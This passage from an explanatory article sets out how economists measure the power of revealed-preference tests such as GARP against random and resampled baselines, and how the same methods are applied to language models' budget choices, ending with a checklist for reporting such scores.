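Economists have compared real behaviour with random behaviour for decades. They test whether a person's purchases are consistent with maximising a utility function, which is a reward function over baskets of goods, by looking for contradictions. Suppose a consumer has 10 dollars to spend each day. On Monday, apples cost 1 dollar and loaves cost 2, and the consumer buys two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the consumer buys four apples and two loaves. These choices contradict each other because on each day the consumer passed up the other day's basket, which would have cost only 8 dollars.

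The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids contradictions of this kind, including longer cycles over many days. A well-behaved utility function can explain all the purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP. GARP is a pass-or-fail rule like those in temporal logic, and it can be just as uninformative. If a household's income rises every year while relative prices hardly change, each year it can afford the baskets it bought in earlier years but not the ones it will buy later, so no purchases could produce a contradiction.

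Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, measured how demanding such a test is by applying it to consumers who spend at random. The test's power is the share of these consumers who fail it, or one minus the random satisfaction rate. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea to Gary Becker, who in 1962 described consumers choosing at random on their budget lines.

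In the example with apples and loaves, a random consumer splits the 10 dollars between the two goods, with every split equally likely. On each day, a third of the possible baskets would have been affordable on the other day. A contradiction requires such a basket on both days, so random consumers fail only one time in nine. Passing the test is therefore only 0.12 nats of evidence that a real consumer has stable preferences. With more budgets, the test becomes harder to pass by luck.

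This baseline also depends on what the scorer randomises. The random consumer could draw the proportion of apples in the basket instead of the proportion of money spent on them. Each basket then has a one-half chance of having been affordable on the other day, so random consumers fail a quarter of the time and a pass provides 0.29 nats. Both consumers are "uniformly random", but they use different descriptions of the same baskets, one in money and one in goods, just as the two action lists described the same moves.

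In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a simple score for theories that predict a range of outcomes:

predictive success = hit rate − area

The hit rate is the share of observations that fit the theory, and the area is the share of possible outcomes that would fit it. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) points out that for GARP the area equals the probability that uniformly random budget shares pass the test. Predictive success is therefore the observed pass rate minus the random pass rate. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero if real consumers pass as often as random ones.

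Selten's score rewards strictness less than information gain does. Suppose that four of five demonstrations satisfy a very strict rule that random actions satisfy once in a thousand runs. Its information gain is 25.1 nats, against 9.43 for the joint rule about the hazard and the goal, which all five demonstrations satisfy. Selten's score reverses this ranking with the same baseline, giving the strict rule 0.80 and the joint rule 0.85. It does not prevent overfitting, since a rule that fits only the five demonstrations still scores almost exactly 1.

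Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied this score to a panel of Spanish households to find out whether a high pass rate is a success for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They concluded that taking the area into account can radically change how well the theory seems to perform.

Random pass rates vary widely even between rules in the same experiment. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) tests whether people who face several decisions at once make each one in isolation or consider them together. For one pair of decisions, random choices pass the test of isolated choice 9.1% of the time and a corresponding test of joint choice 42.7% of the time. If real people passed both tests equally often, the result would therefore be much better evidence for isolated choice than for joint choice.

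Allowing mistakes also has a large effect. The random agent's chance of passing rises from 9.1% to 25.6% if one error is allowed and to 40.5% if two are. With two errors allowed, the evidence from a pass falls from 2.40 nats to 0.90. A scorer who allows errors in the demonstrations must allow the random agent the same number.

### Benchmarks made from real choices

Economists have also built random consumers out of real choices, because real consumers do not spread their purchases evenly over everything they can afford. For each budget, the simulated consumer makes the same choice as a randomly selected participant who faced that budget. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) compares benchmarks of this type with Bronars's on two experiments. In one, participants divided money between themselves and another person at varying rates of exchange. In the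 other, they traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it.

Fewer than 10% of participants in the experiment on sharing violated GARP. Many of their choices, however, lay near the points where budget lines cross, where a small inconsistency is enough to cause a violation, so the low rate does not necessarily mean the test was easy. Andreoni and colleagues therefore argue that this design can be considered the more efficient of the two, even though the experiment with prizes found more violations. A uniform benchmark would not show this because it does not account for where people actually choose.

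Resampled choices are a poor baseline when participants are too alike. If all participants had the same preferences and made no mistakes, mixing their choices would produce another perfectly consistent consumer. The resampled choices would then pass the consistency test every time, and the experiment would seem to provide no evidence of utility maximisation even though every participant was maximising utility. An observer who resamples the actions of several robots built for the same task would have the same problem.

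The choice of benchmark can greatly change how much evidence a pass provides. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) used both resampled choices and 10,000 sets of uniformly random ones, for problems with ten budgets each. Between 23% and 68% of the random sets satisfied GARP, depending on how they were generated. A participant who passes provides 1.47 nats of evidence at the lower rate and 0.39 at the higher one.

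Another approach keeps the real choices but breaks their connection with prices. *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015) did this by pairing consumption data from Hungarian trade statistics with randomly generated prices. GARP often held anyway, so the paper advises against using it to study the structure of demand. A stricter rule, which also requires consumers to keep buying goods in the same proportions as they get richer, was much harder to satisfy by chance.

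Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, turned this idea into a test for individual consumers. They measure fit with the critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 if purchases satisfy GARP and lower if they satisfy it only approximately. One minus the index is the smallest share of the budget that we must let the consumer waste on each purchase to count them as maximising utility. The consumer with the apples and loaves has an index of 0.8. Researchers often accept an index of 0.90 or 0.95. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, but admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental.

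The test replaces these fixed thresholds with a comparison. It keeps each budget but shuffles which budget is matched with which set of purchase proportions, then recomputes the index. If the consumer ignores prices, the real order should fit no better than a shuffled one. In an example with nine purchases, the index was 0.984, and 2.49% of the 362,880 possible orders did at least as well. A fit this good would therefore have about a 2.5% chance of occurring if the consumer ignored prices, and calculating that chance does not require assuming a distribution of random choices.

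Cherchye and colleagues applied the test to laboratory participants who each made 50 choices about sharing money, and to 494 supermarket customers over 26 four-week periods. The table gives the percentage of people whose behaviour the test could distinguish from random behaviour, at three levels of strictness:

| Data and model | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, two goods | 88 | 82 | 72 |
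| Laboratory, three goods | 94 | 92 | 83 |
| Supermarket, any well-behaved utility | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Supermarket, quasi-linear utility | 49 | 39 | 24 |

The supermarket customers had an average index of 0.95, which would pass the usual threshold. Yet at the 1% level, the test could distinguish only one in ten of them from someone who ignores prices. Their purchases fit the theory well because almost any purchases at those prices would have fit it well.

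The last row uses a narrower theory, in which the benefit of one outside good rises in proportion to its amount. This theory fits worse, with a median index of 0.84 instead of 0.97, but it distinguishes more than twice as many customers from random behaviour at the 1% level. A scorer who compared only the fit would have chosen the broader theory, even though it has less evidence behind it.

Failing to reject randomness does not show that a person has no aim. With eight choices between two goods, the test at the 10% level rejected randomness for only 55% of simulated consumers who wasted at most 1% of their budget, and at the 1% level it did so for none. Choices also count as random by definition if the proportions bought do not depend on prices, even when the buyers have clear preferences. Cherchye and colleagues describe a household in which Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit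 of milk, Bob always buys the reverse, and chance decides who goes shopping.

The same shuffling works for demonstrations when the situation does not depend on the agent's earlier actions. Suppose a mouse turns left or right in ten trials, with the cheese on each side five times, and always finds it. Only one of the 252 ways to order five left and five right turns matches the cheese every time, so a random shuffle would do as well with a probability of 0.4%. If a mouse always turns right, every shuffled order is identical, so the test gives no evidence of a goal. Shuffling preserves how often the mouse turns each way, so the scorer does not have to estimate it.

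In a longer task, each action changes later situations, so shuffling single steps could produce impossible sequences, such as a robot vacuuming with a dead battery. An observer with recordings from several maps could instead replay each sequence of actions on a different map from the one where it was recorded, and check how often the actions satisfy the rule there.

### Tests of language models' choices

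Researchers have given the same budget tasks to language models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models on a version in which the model divides 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, then receives the payoff from one of them, chosen at random. Each simulated participant does this 25 times with different rates. In another task, the model divides the points between itself and another person.

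The tasks come from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 on risk, choices over time, sharing and food. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of human participants in similar experiments. Of the simulated random participants, 99.9% violated GARP, so satisfying it gives about 6.9 nats of evidence against uniformly random choice. The study also subtracted the average index of random choices from each participant's index, and repeated the power calculation with resampled choices.

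A separate baseline for each participant is useful when participants face different budgets. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) subtracts a simulated index for each shopper in its supermarket data, because some shoppers' prices and incomes make contradictions much easier to detect than others' do.

Even a strict random benchmark may not rule out a simple explanation. A model that ignored the exchange rates and always answered "50 points each" would satisfy GARP perfectly, because a consumer with one standard type of utility function also spends a fixed share of the budget on each good. The model would beat 99.9% of random participants.

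Whether a permutation test detects this depends on what it shuffles. Shuffling the shares of points would change nothing, so the test would give no evidence of a response to prices. Shuffling the proportions of the payoffs, as Cherchye and colleagues do with goods, would create contradictions, and the same model could look like a utility maximiser. Cherchye and colleagues note that their method adapts easily to shares, and reporting both versions seems sensible for language models. A scorer should also check directly whether the model changes its allocation when the exchange rate changes.

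Later work suggests that consistency depends on the setting. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study in which assigning a model a role, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. It also notes that tests with two goods and few budgets are relatively lenient, and that larger tests would be easy to run because language models can make thousands of choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that language models can look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others. It adds that treating a prompt as a budget and generated text as a purchase is an assumption.

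Results also vary with the wording of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) has models choose from a menu with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. It finds a clear difference between choosing coherently on economic content and being unaffected by features that should not matter. A scorer can test for such effects by renaming and reordering the options and doing the same for the random benchmark.

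### What to report

A score is much easier to judge if the scorer reports it with the following details:

- **Action set.** List the actions available in each situation, say which ones were merged as duplicates, and give the score under at least one other reasonable list.
- **Horizon.** Give the number of steps over which the rule applies, the lengths of the recordings and any discount factor. In the hazard example, one extra random step per recording was enough to reverse the ranking.
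- **Continuation assumption.** Say what the demonstrator does after the last recorded step, and how much of the score comes from unobserved steps.
- **At least two baselines.** Use the uniform random policy and the most plausible explanation that does not involve the proposed goal, such as a habit or an already known task. Say whether the second baseline is part of the models or only subtracted at the end.
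- **Number of candidates.** Count every rule that the search could have returned, compare the best score with ln K, and give the result of running the search on random behaviour if that is affordable.
- **Uncertainty.** Give the simulation error in the random rate and the sampling error in the observed one. Five successes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a demonstrator who satisfies the rule only 55% of the time. Say also how often the winning rule still wins when the demonstrations are resampled.
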